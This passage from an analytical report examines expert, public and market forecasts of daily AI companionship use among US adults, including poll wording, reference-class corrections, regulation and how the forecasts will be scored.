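By then 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had been active in the institute's earlier studies. None of the four expert groups is made up of psychologists or people who study how the public adopts new media, and that matters more for this question than for most other LEAP questions.

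Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy, although these can hardly encourage more careful forecasts for 2041. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, and so probably less than ten minutes on companions. More than a fifth of the experts work in the AI industry, but forecasts differed little between the expert groups across LEAP's questions.

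The experts forecast the share of US adults who will "self-report using AI for companionship at least once daily" by 1 January of 2028, 2031 and 2041. The published results label these dates 2027, 2030 and 2040. Everyone first saw AP-NORC's figures, with a note that the pollster hadn't defined companionship. Each person then gave three values that they thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, respectively, of falling below.

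| Experts' forecasts of daily use | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 25% values | 7% | 10% | 15% |
| Median of the 50% values | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Median of the 75% values | 15% | 25% | 45% |
| Middle half of the experts' 50% values | 8–15% | 11–25% | 16–40% |

For 2040, the range from 15% to 45% reflects a typical expert's uncertainty, while the range from 16% to 40% reflects disagreement among the experts. A tenth of the experts expected more than 60% of adults to use AI for companionship every day by then. Superforecasters gave similar answers. The public's median for 2040 was 20%, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 15% and 25%, so a typical member of the public expected less use than a typical expert and was more certain.

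The experts' median forecasts start from 6% in mid-2025 and rise by about 1.6 percentage points a year until the end of 2027, 1.7 until 2030 and 1.5 until 2040. This growth is almost linear, although adoption usually follows an S-curve. Combining forecasts from experts who expect different saturation levels can flatten the curve. The experts also had only one poll to start from, so they could not extrapolate from earlier growth in daily companionship.

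The typical expert saw less than a one in four chance that daily use of AI companions would stay level or fall by 2027, since the median 25th-percentile forecast for that year is above the starting level. This confidence may be justified, because general chatbot use was growing fast. But hours spent in Second Life fell while other measures were still rising, and we can't tell from a single poll whether companion use is at an early stage or near a peak.

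### Reasons for high and low forecasts

Panelists with high forecasts often cited loneliness first. One noted that the US Surgeon General had declared it an epidemic in 2023, with about half of adults measurably lonely. This figure shows that many people want company, but it doesn't measure how many will accept it from software. Panelists with low forecasts thought most people would find an AI companion unfulfilling, or would see relying on one as "a kind of failure".

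The forecasters who predicted high use also expected much better companions, with long memories and perhaps a body in virtual reality. They were probably right to expect rapid technical progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress. But better software doesn't guarantee wider use. Amazon rebuilt Alexa on language models, and smart speaker sales are still falling.

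Another argument was that phones, cars and glasses will bring AI to people who never look for a companion. One panelist already had "Grok in my car, Alexa in my kitchen, and Meta in my glasses", and missed them when they weren't available, but didn't use them for companionship. Someone like this talks to AI every day but would truthfully answer "never" to AP-NORC's question about companionship. Wider access will raise the figure being forecast only if people start to describe these exchanges as companionship.

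High and low forecasters both expected young people to use companions more than older people. High forecasters thought today's teenagers would keep the habit as adults, while low forecasters expected older people to resist and the novelty to wear off. By 2040, everyone who was under 30 in 2025 will be under 45, and adults under 45 will make up a little under half of all adults. If 13% of them use a companion daily, which is the highest figure for today's teenagers, and 6% of older adults do, generational change alone would bring daily use to roughly 9% of all adults. To reach 30%, use would also have to grow a great deal within each generation.

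Panelists also disagreed about regulation. High forecasters commonly held that "government regulation is unlikely", while some low forecasters expected suicides possibly linked to AI companions to lead to restrictions. Those low forecasters were right that restrictions would come, as California's 2025 law and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s show, but the ban doesn't apply to adults, the only people the forecast covers.

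### Facebook and therapy as comparisons

One panelist with a high forecast chose Facebook as the best guide to the scale of AI companions. The panelist cited Pew's finding that about half of American adults used Facebook daily in 2021. The comparison has some merit because Facebook was free, ran on devices people already owned and became a habit. But people returned to Facebook because their friends were there, a reason that doesn't apply to AI companions. Facebook is also one of the most successful media products in history, and a forecaster who chose Second Life instead would have predicted almost no use.

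The comparison also compares a whole product with one use of another. Daily Facebook use included visits for any reason, so its equivalent is daily chatbot use for any purpose, which was 24% in Pew's 2026 survey. AP-NORC found that 6% of adults used AI daily for companionship, about a third of the 19% who used it daily for personal activities. If that proportion holds and daily chatbot use rises to 50%, as high as Facebook's, about 16% of adults would use AI for company daily. The more cautious estimate of 4%, a sixth of Pew's 24%, would give about 8%. Both results are well below the experts' 30%.

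One panelist who gave a low forecast compared companions with therapy, writing that "About a quarter of U.S. adults go to therapy" and expecting AI use to level off there if that was the size of the market. Murphy and colleagues think the figure may come from a 2024 study by KFF, a health research organisation, in which about 23% of adults had received counselling or medication for their mental health in the past year. That would include people who took medication but had no therapy.

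The larger problem is that a quarter of adults is a limit on yearly use, since people in therapy rarely see a therapist every day. Applying AP-NORC's proportion of daily users (6 of 16) to 23% gives about 9% for daily use. As a limit on daily use, a quarter of adults isn't low, because it is well above the experts' median for 2030.

Therapy use is probably not an upper limit on AI companion use. Therapy costs money and has waiting lists, so many people who want someone to talk to never get it, and a free chatbot could reach them. Many people also want company without needing treatment. The comparison is more useful as a reminder that most people who get help with their feelings don't get it every day.

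### Updates in 2026

The companion forecast is now more than a year old, and the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't seem to have published a new one. It planned to start repeating old questions in the panel's second year. The first one it repeated, in April and May 2026, was about AI's overall effect on society by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts who answered both times raised their average forecast from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale that ends at 10, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. They might raise their companion forecasts too, but expecting AI to affect society more doesn't imply expecting more people to confide in it.

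In the same survey, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. This is consistent with either a high or a low forecast of companion use. People might form fewer friendships because they talk to AI instead, or a widespread belief that this is happening might keep others away from companions. The next two rounds covered other subjects: catastrophes and cybercrime in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the benefits of AI in its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

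Meanwhile, others have begun to repeat the old forecast inaccurately. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read yearly survey of the field, gives the right percentages for 2027 and 2040 but describes them as the share of adults who "will use an AI companion daily". The experts had forecast how many people will say they use AI for companionship, which ChatGPT can provide. A reader who takes "an AI companion" to mean an app such as Replika would think the forecast far bolder than it is. The same summary gives the experts' forecast for work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 as 80%. LEAP's figure is 18%, so the 80% is probably a misprint, but anyone who used the Stanford text to score the panel would get a very wrong result.

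### How the choice of poll may decide the result

Some LEAP questions will resolve based on the panel's own later opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded its account of one such result after critics objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The companion question will resolve based on polls, which is a better method, though the polls may disagree with each other.

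Under the resolution rule, a nationally representative poll qualifies if a credible organisation, such as AP-NORC, Pew or Gallup, asks people whether they use AI at least once a day for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". AP-NORC's wording, which mentioned only companionship, is also acceptable, so both narrow and broad questions seem to qualify. If several polls qualify, the institute will by default use "the most recent, reliable measure".

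The existing Pew and Elon surveys wouldn't count, because neither asked how often people use AI for companionship. But either could add that question, and the differences in their wording would then affect their estimates of daily use. The table increases the current estimates for each wording by two thirds, the growth in real use that the median expert expects by late 2027.

| Wording of the poll | Daily use now | After growing by two thirds | Ratio of the 10% forecast to the outcome |
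|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship, as Pew asked about it | 1.2–1.5% | 2.0–2.5% | 4 to 5 |
| Companionship or emotional support, as Pew asked about them | 2.9–5.3% | 4.8–8.8% | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Companionship, as AP-NORC asked about it | 6% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Any of Elon's seven purposes | At most 10% | At most 17% | At least 0.6 |

Every row assumes that the experts predicted growth perfectly, yet their forecast could still be five times too high because of differences in wording. The median expert's range for 2027, from 7% to 15%, is narrower than the spread that wording alone produces.

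The timing of the poll adds a smaller uncertainty. The first forecast can be settled by a poll up to 12 months old, so one taken as early as 1 January 2027 would count. If use grows as the experts expect, a poll taken in January 2027 would show a figure about 1.6 points lower than one taken that December.

If no pollster asks a suitable question in time, the institute will run its own survey of at least 1,000 adults on a platform such as CloudResearch or Prolific, copying earlier wording as closely as possible. This guarantees an answer; the Metaculus question on romantic companions had no such guarantee. But people on these platforms, like members of YouGov's panel, may use AI more than others do, and weighting by age, sex, race, region and education wouldn't fully correct for that.

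### Knowing someone who has dated an AI

Metaculus has an open question on when most Americans will personally know someone who has dated an AI. In November 2025, 92 people had made forecasts, with a median of October 2032 and a range from February 2029 to May 2038.

When most Americans will know someone who has dated an AI depends less on how many people do it than on how many of them tell their friends. Suppose 1% of Americans have dated an AI, spread evenly through the population. Someone who would hear about it from any of 100 acquaintances has a 63% chance of knowing at least one such person, so most Americans would already know one. If they would hear about it only from 20 close friends, the chance is 18%.

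Nobody knows what share of people have romantic relationships with AI. AllMind's *Would you ever turn to AI for companionship* reports a Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in which 1% used AI for romantic relationships. In July 2026, Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI* found a share of 10%, but for something much less serious. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots* reasonably doubted another survey's finding that nearly 30% had dated an AI. It also cites an analysis of a Reddit group for people with AI partners, in which only 6.5% had set out to find romance, and many of the others might not say they had "dated" an AI.

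A survey could still answer the question directly by asking people whether they know someone who has dated an AI. But respondents would have to decide for themselves what counts as dating, and if the word's meaning changed, the timing could shift by years.

### Company leaders

The heads of today's leading AI companies have mostly forecast what AI will be able to do, whereas cable executives in the 1990s forecast how many homes would have interactive television and by when. Murphy and colleagues collected prominent statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about human-level AI, jobs and a change bigger than the Industrial Revolution. None of the statements includes a forecast of how many people will use AI for company.

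Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about AI progress, and that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Their record is far better than that of the cable companies, but they were forecasting technology that their own staff were building. Their accuracy there is no reason to trust an executive's guess about what lonely people will do.

### Market-size forecasts

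Market research firms publish dollar figures for AI companions and sell the full reports behind them. *AI Companion Statistics 2026*, a page on a website about AI girlfriends, collects several. It is a weak source for the firms' methods but useful for comparing their headline figures.

| Firm | 2025 | 2026 | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand View Research | $36.8 billion | $48.0 billion | $318 billion by 2033 |
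| The Business Research Company | $18.35 billion | $24.09 billion | $70.91 billion by 2030 |
| Fortune Business Insights | $37.73 billion | $49.52 billion | $435.9 billion, which growth of 31% a year would reach in 2034 |

The three firms' estimates of the market's size in 2025 differ by a factor of two, but all three forecast growth of about 31% a year. If each firm's growth rate holds until 2030, the forecasts for that year range from $71 billion to $147 billion, still a factor of two apart. Nearly all of their disagreement is about what to count as part of the market today. It isn't clear that the firms arrived at their growth rates independently, so their agreement may not confirm the forecasts.

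These totals include voice assistants and business software as well as consumer companions. According to the same page, published figures for the market range from $2 billion to $48 billion. By a rough calculation, the larger figures can't be for companion apps alone. At Character.AI's price of $9.99 a month, the apps would need 307 million subscribers to earn $36.8 billion a year. That is about 600 times the number of paying users that Fortune reported for Replika in 2024.

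Revenue is also a poor measure of how many people use AI companions, because general chatbots, many of them free, account for most companionship, as *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* also finds. If someone pays for ChatGPT to write reports and also talks to it about a divorce, no accounting rule can determine how much of the subscription is companion revenue. Advertising could raise revenue without adding users, and cheaper subscriptions could add users without raising revenue.

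### How these forecasts compare with older ones

| Forecast | Quantity | Population | Due | Can anyone judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts: 10%, 15% and 30% | Self-reported daily use for companionship | US adults | January 2028, 2031 and 2041 | Yes, but the choice of poll could change the result several-fold |
| LEAP's public: 20% | The same | US adults | January 2041 | As for the experts |
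| Metaculus: October 2032 | Knowing someone who has dated an AI | Americans | When most do | Only with a survey on this point and a meaning for "dated" |
| Company leaders | What AI can do | None | Mostly by 2030 | Not as forecasts of companion use |
| Grand View Research: $318 billion | Revenue, broadly defined | World | 2033 | Hardly, without the firm's own count |
| The Business Research Company: $70.91 billion | Revenue, broadly defined | World | 2030 | Hardly, without the firm's own count |
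| Fortune Business Insights: $435.9 billion | Revenue, broadly defined | World | About 2034 | Hardly, without the firm's own count |

The LEAP forecast is constructed like the better past forecasts. Like the 2005 robot survey, whose forecast for entertainment robots was only about a third too high, it starts from a published count and gives a date. But the same robot survey later supplied the outcome, whereas LEAP's starting point and outcome may come from different pollsters. LEAP also states its uncertainty, which hardly any of the older forecasts did, and its panelists benefit from being right, not from selling companions.

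The forecast's focus on daily companionship is more worrying, because that is habitual use, and all four earlier forecasts of habitual use, which came from Gartner, were too high. Gartner's 2022 metaverse forecast was too high even though it also specified a population, a date and a minimum amount of use.

Current market-size forecasts for AI companions most resemble Forrester's forecast of $25 billion for interactive television and the robot survey's forecast of $4 billion for entertainment robots. All four past money forecasts whose direction of error is known were too high. The new forecasts may never be as visibly wrong, because a firm that includes voice assistants and business software can keep widening the category until the total matches its forecast.

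The Metaculus question most resembles Gartner's prediction that people would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse. Both describe a striking scene in everyday words, and in both cases the answer depends on a word that nobody defined. However, the Metaculus forecasters gave a nine-year range instead of a single date.

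## How to correct a forecast of AI companion use with the past record

The median expert on the LEAP panel expects 15% of American adults to use AI for companionship every day by the end of 2030. Most earlier forecasts of interactive media were too high, which is a reason to lower that number. Reference class forecasting is a way to decide how far to lower it. The forecaster collects past forecasts of similar things, measures how far they missed, and assumes the new forecast will miss in much the same way. The forecaster considers what is special about the present case only after making that correction.

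The order matters because a forecaster can always find reasons to think the current case is different. In 2000 Forrester could correctly point out that recorders and digital boxes were already on sale, but its $25 billion forecast for interactive television still failed.

### Which past forecasts count as similar

A narrow reference class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases. Virtual pets are most like AI companions in purpose, and voice assistants are most like them in technology, but the virtual pet forecasts covered only toy sales.

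The quantity being forecast probably matters more than the medium. LEAP's question is about a daily habit, and all four past forecasts of habitual use were too high, whereas forecasts of devices were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. But Gartner made all four forecasts of habitual use, so the pattern may be specific to that firm.

The forecaster also has to decide how much weight to give the class relative to the panel's own reasons. The 2022 tournament on existential risk provides some evidence. On its 38 resolved questions, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably,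 and there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule.

LEAP's 15% is a median of this kind, so it deserves more trust than a number from one analyst or one cable company. It still needs a correction, because a forecast of no change, which here would be 6%, is a serious alternative.

### Correcting the growth rather than the level

The simplest correction is to divide the forecast by 2.5, the median ratio for all 26 scored forecasts. That lowers LEAP's forecast from 15% to 6%, exactly the level AP-NORC measured in July 2025. This corrects too much. Many of the old forecasts were for products that hardly anyone had yet, so the whole forecast was a guess. AP-NORC had already measured the first six points of LEAP's forecast, and only the growth beyond that is in doubt.

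It is better to correct the growth, on a logarithmic scale so that a doubling counts the same from any starting level.

1. Growth from 6% to 15% is ln(15 ÷ 6), or 0.92.
2. Multiply this by the share of forecast growth that occurred in past cases. If the share was a half, the result is 0.46.
3. Convert back: 6% × e^0.46 is about 9.5%.

One half is a placeholder that gives the panel and the no-change rule equal weight. To replace it with a value based on the record, the scorer needs past forecasts with a known starting level, and seven of the 26 are suitable.

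| Forecast | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Share of forecast log growth that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate, 2016: US homes with a speaker | 8.8 million | 21.4 million | 30 million | 1.38 |
| UNECE and IFR, 2004: entertainment robots sold to date | 0.69 million | 3.19 million | 2.8 million | 0.91 |
| UNECE and IFR, 2005: the same | 0.9 million | 3.4 million | 2.8 million | 0.85 |
| Forrester, 2017: US homes with a speaker | 18% | 51% | 36% | 0.67 |
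| Juniper, 2017: the same | 18% | 55% | 36% | 0.62 |
| Myers, about 2000: interactive TV advertising | $20 million | $215 million | $50 million | 0.39 |
| OC&C, 2018: US voice shopping | $2 billion | $40 billion | $3.8 billion | 0.21 |

Several of these numbers are rough. Activate's forecast may have counted speakers instead of homes, Myers's starting figure was an estimate, and the outcome for OC&C's forecast is based on a guess about spending. The speaker forecasts start from a share of adults and end with a share of homes.

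The two robot forecasts largely cover the same sales, and Forrester and Juniper forecast the same thing in the same year. Averaging each pair leaves five separate cases, with shares of 0.21, 0.39, 0.64, 0.88 and 1.38. The median, 0.64, gives a corrected forecast of 6% × e^(0.92 × 0.64), or about 11%.

Two other forecasts could arguably be added to the list. Bandai's production of Tamagotchis started from a known sales figure and ended close to total sales, so adding it would raise the median share to 0.76 and the corrected forecast to 12%. Time Warner's network also had a few homes when the company forecast 7.65 million, but it closed. Its share would be the lowest on the list, and adding it alone would lower the corrected forecast to 9.6%. Adding both would leave the median at 0.64.

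### The corrected forecast for 2030

The corrected forecast depends on the reference class, but it depends more on which poll the forecaster starts from. Pew didn't ask how often people use AI for companionship, so the last two columns use daily rates estimated from its figures, about 4% if emotional support counts and about 1.35% if it doesn't. Both columns rest on the assumption that the panel's reasons support the same proportional growth from a lower start.

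| Reference class | Cases | Median share of growth | From AP-NORC's 6% | From Pew, with emotional support | From Pew, companionship only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the panel's growth, uncorrected | – | 1 | 15% | 10% | 3.4% |
| Devices | 3 | 0.88 | 13% | 9% | 3.0% |
| All cases with a starting level | 5 | 0.64 | 11% | 7% | 2.4% |
| Money | 2 | 0.30 | 8% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Habitual use | 1 | 0 | 6% | 4% | 1.35% |

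The last row is based on Strategy Analytics' forecast that the active share of virtual world accounts would rise from under 10% to 27% by 2017. No count exists for 2017, but the share hadn't risen after three years. A single case without a final figure is very weak evidence, but it is the only habit forecast with a known starting figure.

The row for all five cases seems the best starting point. The correction may need to be smaller than the one in that row because the panel used a median, or larger because it was forecasting a habit. Nothing in the record shows which of these matters more, so 11% can be left unchanged.

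Some forecasters might prefer to treat the panel's 15% as a belief about the final level, for instance if they think a certain share of adults is lonely enough to want a companion. Growth from 4% to 15% is then 1.32 on the log scale, and the corrected figure is 9% instead of 7%.

Pew's figures are a sensible alternative because policymakers already use them. Shimabukuro (2026) notes that the Congressional Research Service gave lawmakers the same 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship that August. It is safer to take the figures from Pew than from a summary. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, puts companionship or emotional support at 14% of adults. That appears to be the sum of the two figures, which double-counts everyone who chose both answers.

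### Widening the range

Five cases can't support a narrow range. If a sixth case resembles the other five, it is equally likely to fall in any of six places: below the lowest, above the highest, or in one of the four gaps between them. It therefore has only a two-in-three chance of falling between the lowest, 0.21, and the highest, 1.38. For companion use, that range corresponds to 7% to 21%.

A range with a 50% chance of containing the outcome runs roughly from 0.30, midway between the two lowest shares, to 1.13, midway between the two highest. This gives a forecast of 8% to 17%.

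Even that range leaves out the possibility that daily use falls. None of the five quantities shrank, partly because the calculation uses logarithms and so can't include a product whose use fell to zero. Lowering the bottom of the range to 6%, the level of daily use in 2025, gives about a one in four chance that use in 2030 will be no higher. The corrected forecast is then 11%, with a middle half from 6% to 17%. The panel's forecast was 15%, with a range from 10% to 25%. If daily use in 2025 was 4% instead, the same method gives 7%, with a range from 4% to 11%.

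### The argument that chatbots are different

The best objection to any correction is that AI companions don't face the obstacles that held back the older media. Nobody has to buy new hardware or wait for friends to join. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* found in February 2026 that 49% of U.S. adults already used chatbots, and people who use a chatbot for other reasons can start using it for companionship too. Good Morning America reports that Pew found use rising over time among adults of all ages.

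The objection is partly right, but five of the 26 scored forecasts covered things people could do with equipment they already had. The two lowest of these, for virtual world accounts and for people in virtual worlds, turned out too low. The other three, all from Gartner, were too high: that 80% of Internet users would have a "second life", that a quarter of people would spend an hour a day in the metaverse, and that assistants would handle a fifth of everything people do on their phones. Already having the equipment seems to help people try something, but the two forecasts that required heavy use both failed.

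Growth in general chatbot use would also explain only part of a rise in daily companion use to 15%. *US GenAI Consumer Adoption Forecast H1 2026* (Elliott and Liu, 2026) reports that about half of people online now use AI, double the share of three years ago, and forecasts almost 190 million American users by 2030. If about 300 million Americans are online, about 150 million use AI today, so the forecast implies growth of roughly a quarter. If companion use grew at the same rate, it would rise from 6% to under 8%. To reach 15%, the share of AI users who turn to it for company every day would also have to double.

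Daily companion use has a similar limit. If daily companion users stay at about a third of daily chatbot users, the higher proportion used in the Facebook comparison, about 47% of adults would have to use chatbots daily for 15% to use AI for company every day. That is nearly twice Pew's 24%, but it could well happen by 2030. At the lower proportion, a sixth, 90% of adults would have to use chatbots daily, which is very unlikely.

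One more finding supports leaving the panel's forecast alone. Murphy and colleagues matched 832 members of the public to their scores on 24 earlier short-term forecasting questions, and those with better scores expected more use of AI companions. However, the correlations across the whole set of questions were weak, and the earlier questions were about things like the temperature in May and Meta's share price.

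These points justify correcting the growth instead of the level, and keeping 17% inside the middle half of the range. But they mostly explain why people will try AI companions, so they aren't enough reason to go back to 15% as the central forecast.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

Another argument against lowering forecasts is that forecasters have underestimated AI for years. For example, in 2025 the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. The experts' median estimates were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

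It took about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution produced by one of the company's internal systems, with a proof a computer could check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The next day, two organisations behind Lean, the language in which the proof was written, endorsed the proof.

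AI had therefore done by late 2026 something the median expert had given a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2030. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.64. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. A quarter of the experts said 50% or more.

The question may not resolve for some time, though a delay wouldn't make the panel's forecast any better. The rules require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prizes. If humans share the credit, a majority of five specialists must also agree that AI's part was important and probably indispensable. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but it defends its "unhurried" evaluation and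 is waiting for mathematicians to understand the proof.

This also shows how a reference class can mislead forecasters. Many panelists with low forecasts reasoned from the fact that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution is about 10% in two and a half years and 20% in five and a half, which are the panel's medians for 2027 and 2030. Not every expert did this calculation, but it is based on human mathematicians working without AI, so it leaves out the change in AI.

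The record of interactive media is probably not the wrong class in the same way, because most of the old errors were about what people would pay for and keep doing, and that has changed less than the software. Some forecasts did fail because the software was poor, as with voice assistants that misinterpreted requests. But video on demand worked in Orlando, and smart speakers have now been rebuilt on language models without a revival in sales.

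Forecasts of AI ability don't always err low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was 40% for a very hard mathematics test, where the actual score was 40.7%, and 60% for simple computer tasks, where the actual score was 72.6%. On a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 points too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters were about right on benchmarks, underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. The revenue result is the most relevant to companions because revenue depends on people taking up the product. It favours a high forecast of companion use, although much of that revenue comes from businesses.

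The 2022 tournament shows that forecasters can be too cautious about AI and too hopeful about other technology. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. But the same tournament's forecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. AI companions don't need the investors, sites and buyers that carbon removal did, but their adoption does depend on millions of people wanting to use one every day, and an AI's being better at mathematics doesn't give people a reason to want that.

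### Public doubt

The opposite argument is that even 11% is too high, because the public distrusts AI companions and legislators are restricting them. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots hurt more than help people* found in June 2026 that 39% of adults thought chatbots mostly hurt people who use them for loneliness, 19% thought they mostly help, and 27% weren't sure.

Doubts about chatbots only weakly predict whether people use them. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), adults under 30 were the most critical, with 49% saying that chatbots hurt lonely people. But they are also twice as likely as adults in general to use chatbots for emotional support. Some may have regretted using chatbots this way or seen a friend become dependent. Others may think the practice is bad for people in general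 but fine for them.

People also use AI in general despite having doubts about it. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, most adults said AI is progressing too fast and most expected it to endanger their privacy, yet half used chatbots. If doubt strongly reduced use, either doubt or chatbot use should have been less common.

Doubt could still affect the forecast by changing how people answer the poll. People who have come to think of AI companionship as unhealthy might tick "never" while still talking to ChatGPT every night. To find such a gap, a company would have to compare its users' logs with their survey answers.

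### State laws and age limits

JCOTS reports that legislators in over 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026. It counts 16 bills signed into law and 16 states that had passed one by the end of July, and both counts can be right only if each state passed exactly one. Ten of the laws have provisions specifically for minors. States focused on minors partly because a White House order discouraging state AI regulation made an exception for child safety.

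There seems to be no published evidence yet on how these laws affect use. JCOTS describes the available policy solutions as untested. The best natural experiment may be Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, but Pew last surveyed teenagers in autumn 2025, too early to show whether they stopped using companions after the ban or moved to ChatGPT.

A rough calculation suggests that limits on minors will hardly affect the 2030 figure. People aged 13 to 17 in 2025 will be 18 to 22 by the end of 2030 and will make up about 8% of adults. If 13% of them would have used a companion daily as adults, and growing up under age limits cuts this to 4%, the share for all adults falls by 0.7 percentage points. By 2040 many more adults will have grown up under such limits, so the effect could be several times larger.

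Laws that affect adults would matter more. To keep children out, a service may have to check everyone's age, and some adults won't upload a driving licence to a service where they discuss their loneliness. Rules might also target designs that prolong conversations, which JCOTS lists among the features linked to harm. Such rules would probably reduce hours of use more than the number of daily users. It also matters whether rules cover general chatbots, since most companionship takes place there. JCOTS recommends against treating companion apps as a separate category, and the rules of a state that followed this advice would cover far more people.

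The commission also compares chatbots with social media, where laws lagged behind the platforms' growth despite public concern. That precedent is a reason to expect laws to have little effect by 2030, but it is only one case, and legislators have acted much sooner on chatbots.

### The gap between trial and habit

The gap between trying a companion app and using one often is a stronger reason for caution than doubt or regulation, because pollsters have at least measured it. In Verasight's poll of May 2026, 10% of adults had used a companion app once, 17% had used one several times and 8.4% called themselves frequent users. Of those who had ever tried one, about a quarter were frequent users and more than a quarter had used one only once.

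People who try a product late are often less keen than early users, so the proportion who use it daily may fall as more people try it. In AP-NORC's poll, 16% of adults said they had used AI for companionship. Suppose that share grows two and a half times, to 40%, which is as fast as the panel expects daily use to grow. If 38% of those people still use it daily, the panel's forecast of 15% is right. If only 24% do, the ratio in Verasight's poll, daily use is 9.5%. Verasight's figure is for "frequent" rather than daily use, so the example shows only that trial could grow as fast as the panel expects daily use to grow and still leave daily use near the corrected forecast.

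The proportion could rise instead. Someone who first asks ChatGPT for advice about a quarrel may end up talking to it every evening.

### Scoring the 2027 forecast

The panel's first companion forecast resolves on 1 January 2028. The median expert gave the outcome a 25% chance of falling below 7%, a 50% chance of falling below 10% and a 75% chance of falling below 15%. LEAP will score such forecasts with pinball loss, which penalises each value according to how far it is from the outcome and whether it is too high or too low.

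If the outcome is 4%, the 7% value is three points too high, and its penalty is 0.75 × 3, or 2.25 points. The penalty for the 10% value is 0.5 × 6, or 3 points, and the penalty for the 15% value is 0.25 × 11, or 2.75 points. The average penalty is 2.67 points.

The score means little without something to compare it with. Applying the same correction to 2027 gives about 6%, 8% and 11%, while the no-change rule gives 6% for all three.

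| Outcome | Loss on 7% | Loss on 10% | Loss on 15% | Panel's average | Corrected forecast's average | No-change average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.25 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 2.67 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 8% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 14% | 1.75 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 2.42 | 4.00 |

The panel's forecast is more accurate than the corrected one if the outcome is above about 9.8%. If the outcome is 8%, the panel's forecast is only as accurate as the no-change rule, even though use would have grown by a third.

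Sampling error alone could decide the contest. Cheddar reports a margin of error of 3.6 points for AP-NORC's 2025 poll, but that is for results near 50%, and the margin is about 2 points for a result near 8%. If true daily use is 9%, one poll could easily report 8% and another 10%, which would produce different winners. The choice of pollster could matter even more. A single result should therefore change anyone's view of the panel only slightly, unless it lands far outside the range. The panel's scores on many questions will be better evidence of its skill, and people interested in companion use will learn more from the 2030 result.

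### A checklist for a forecast that can be scored

Most of the faults in the older forecasts were avoidable, and a forecaster can check for them before publishing. Even careful organisers, though, can write ambiguous questions. Murphy and colleagues had to exclude a question about AI in school classrooms from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

1. Name the population and its ages. "Americans" could include teenagers, and "Internet users" leaves some adults out.
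2. Quote the survey question and its answer options word for word. Say whether emotional support, role-play and amusement count.
3. Say whether general chatbots count or only dedicated companion apps.
4. Set a minimum frequency, such as once a day, and make a separate forecast for people who have ever tried a companion.
5. Name the pollster, the way it recruits people and the smallest acceptable sample. Rank the alternatives in case several polls qualify or none does.
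6. Give the dates between which the interviews must take place, since results can appear months later.
7. Take the starting level from the same series that will supply the outcome.
8. Give at least three values with probabilities attached, and the chance that use will be lower than it is today.
9. Write down the reference class, the uncorrected forecast and the correction, so that a scorer can tell which of them failed.
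10. Choose the scoring rule and a rival forecast, such as no change, before the outcome is known.
11. Decide what happens if the pollster changes its wording or the survey never takes place.

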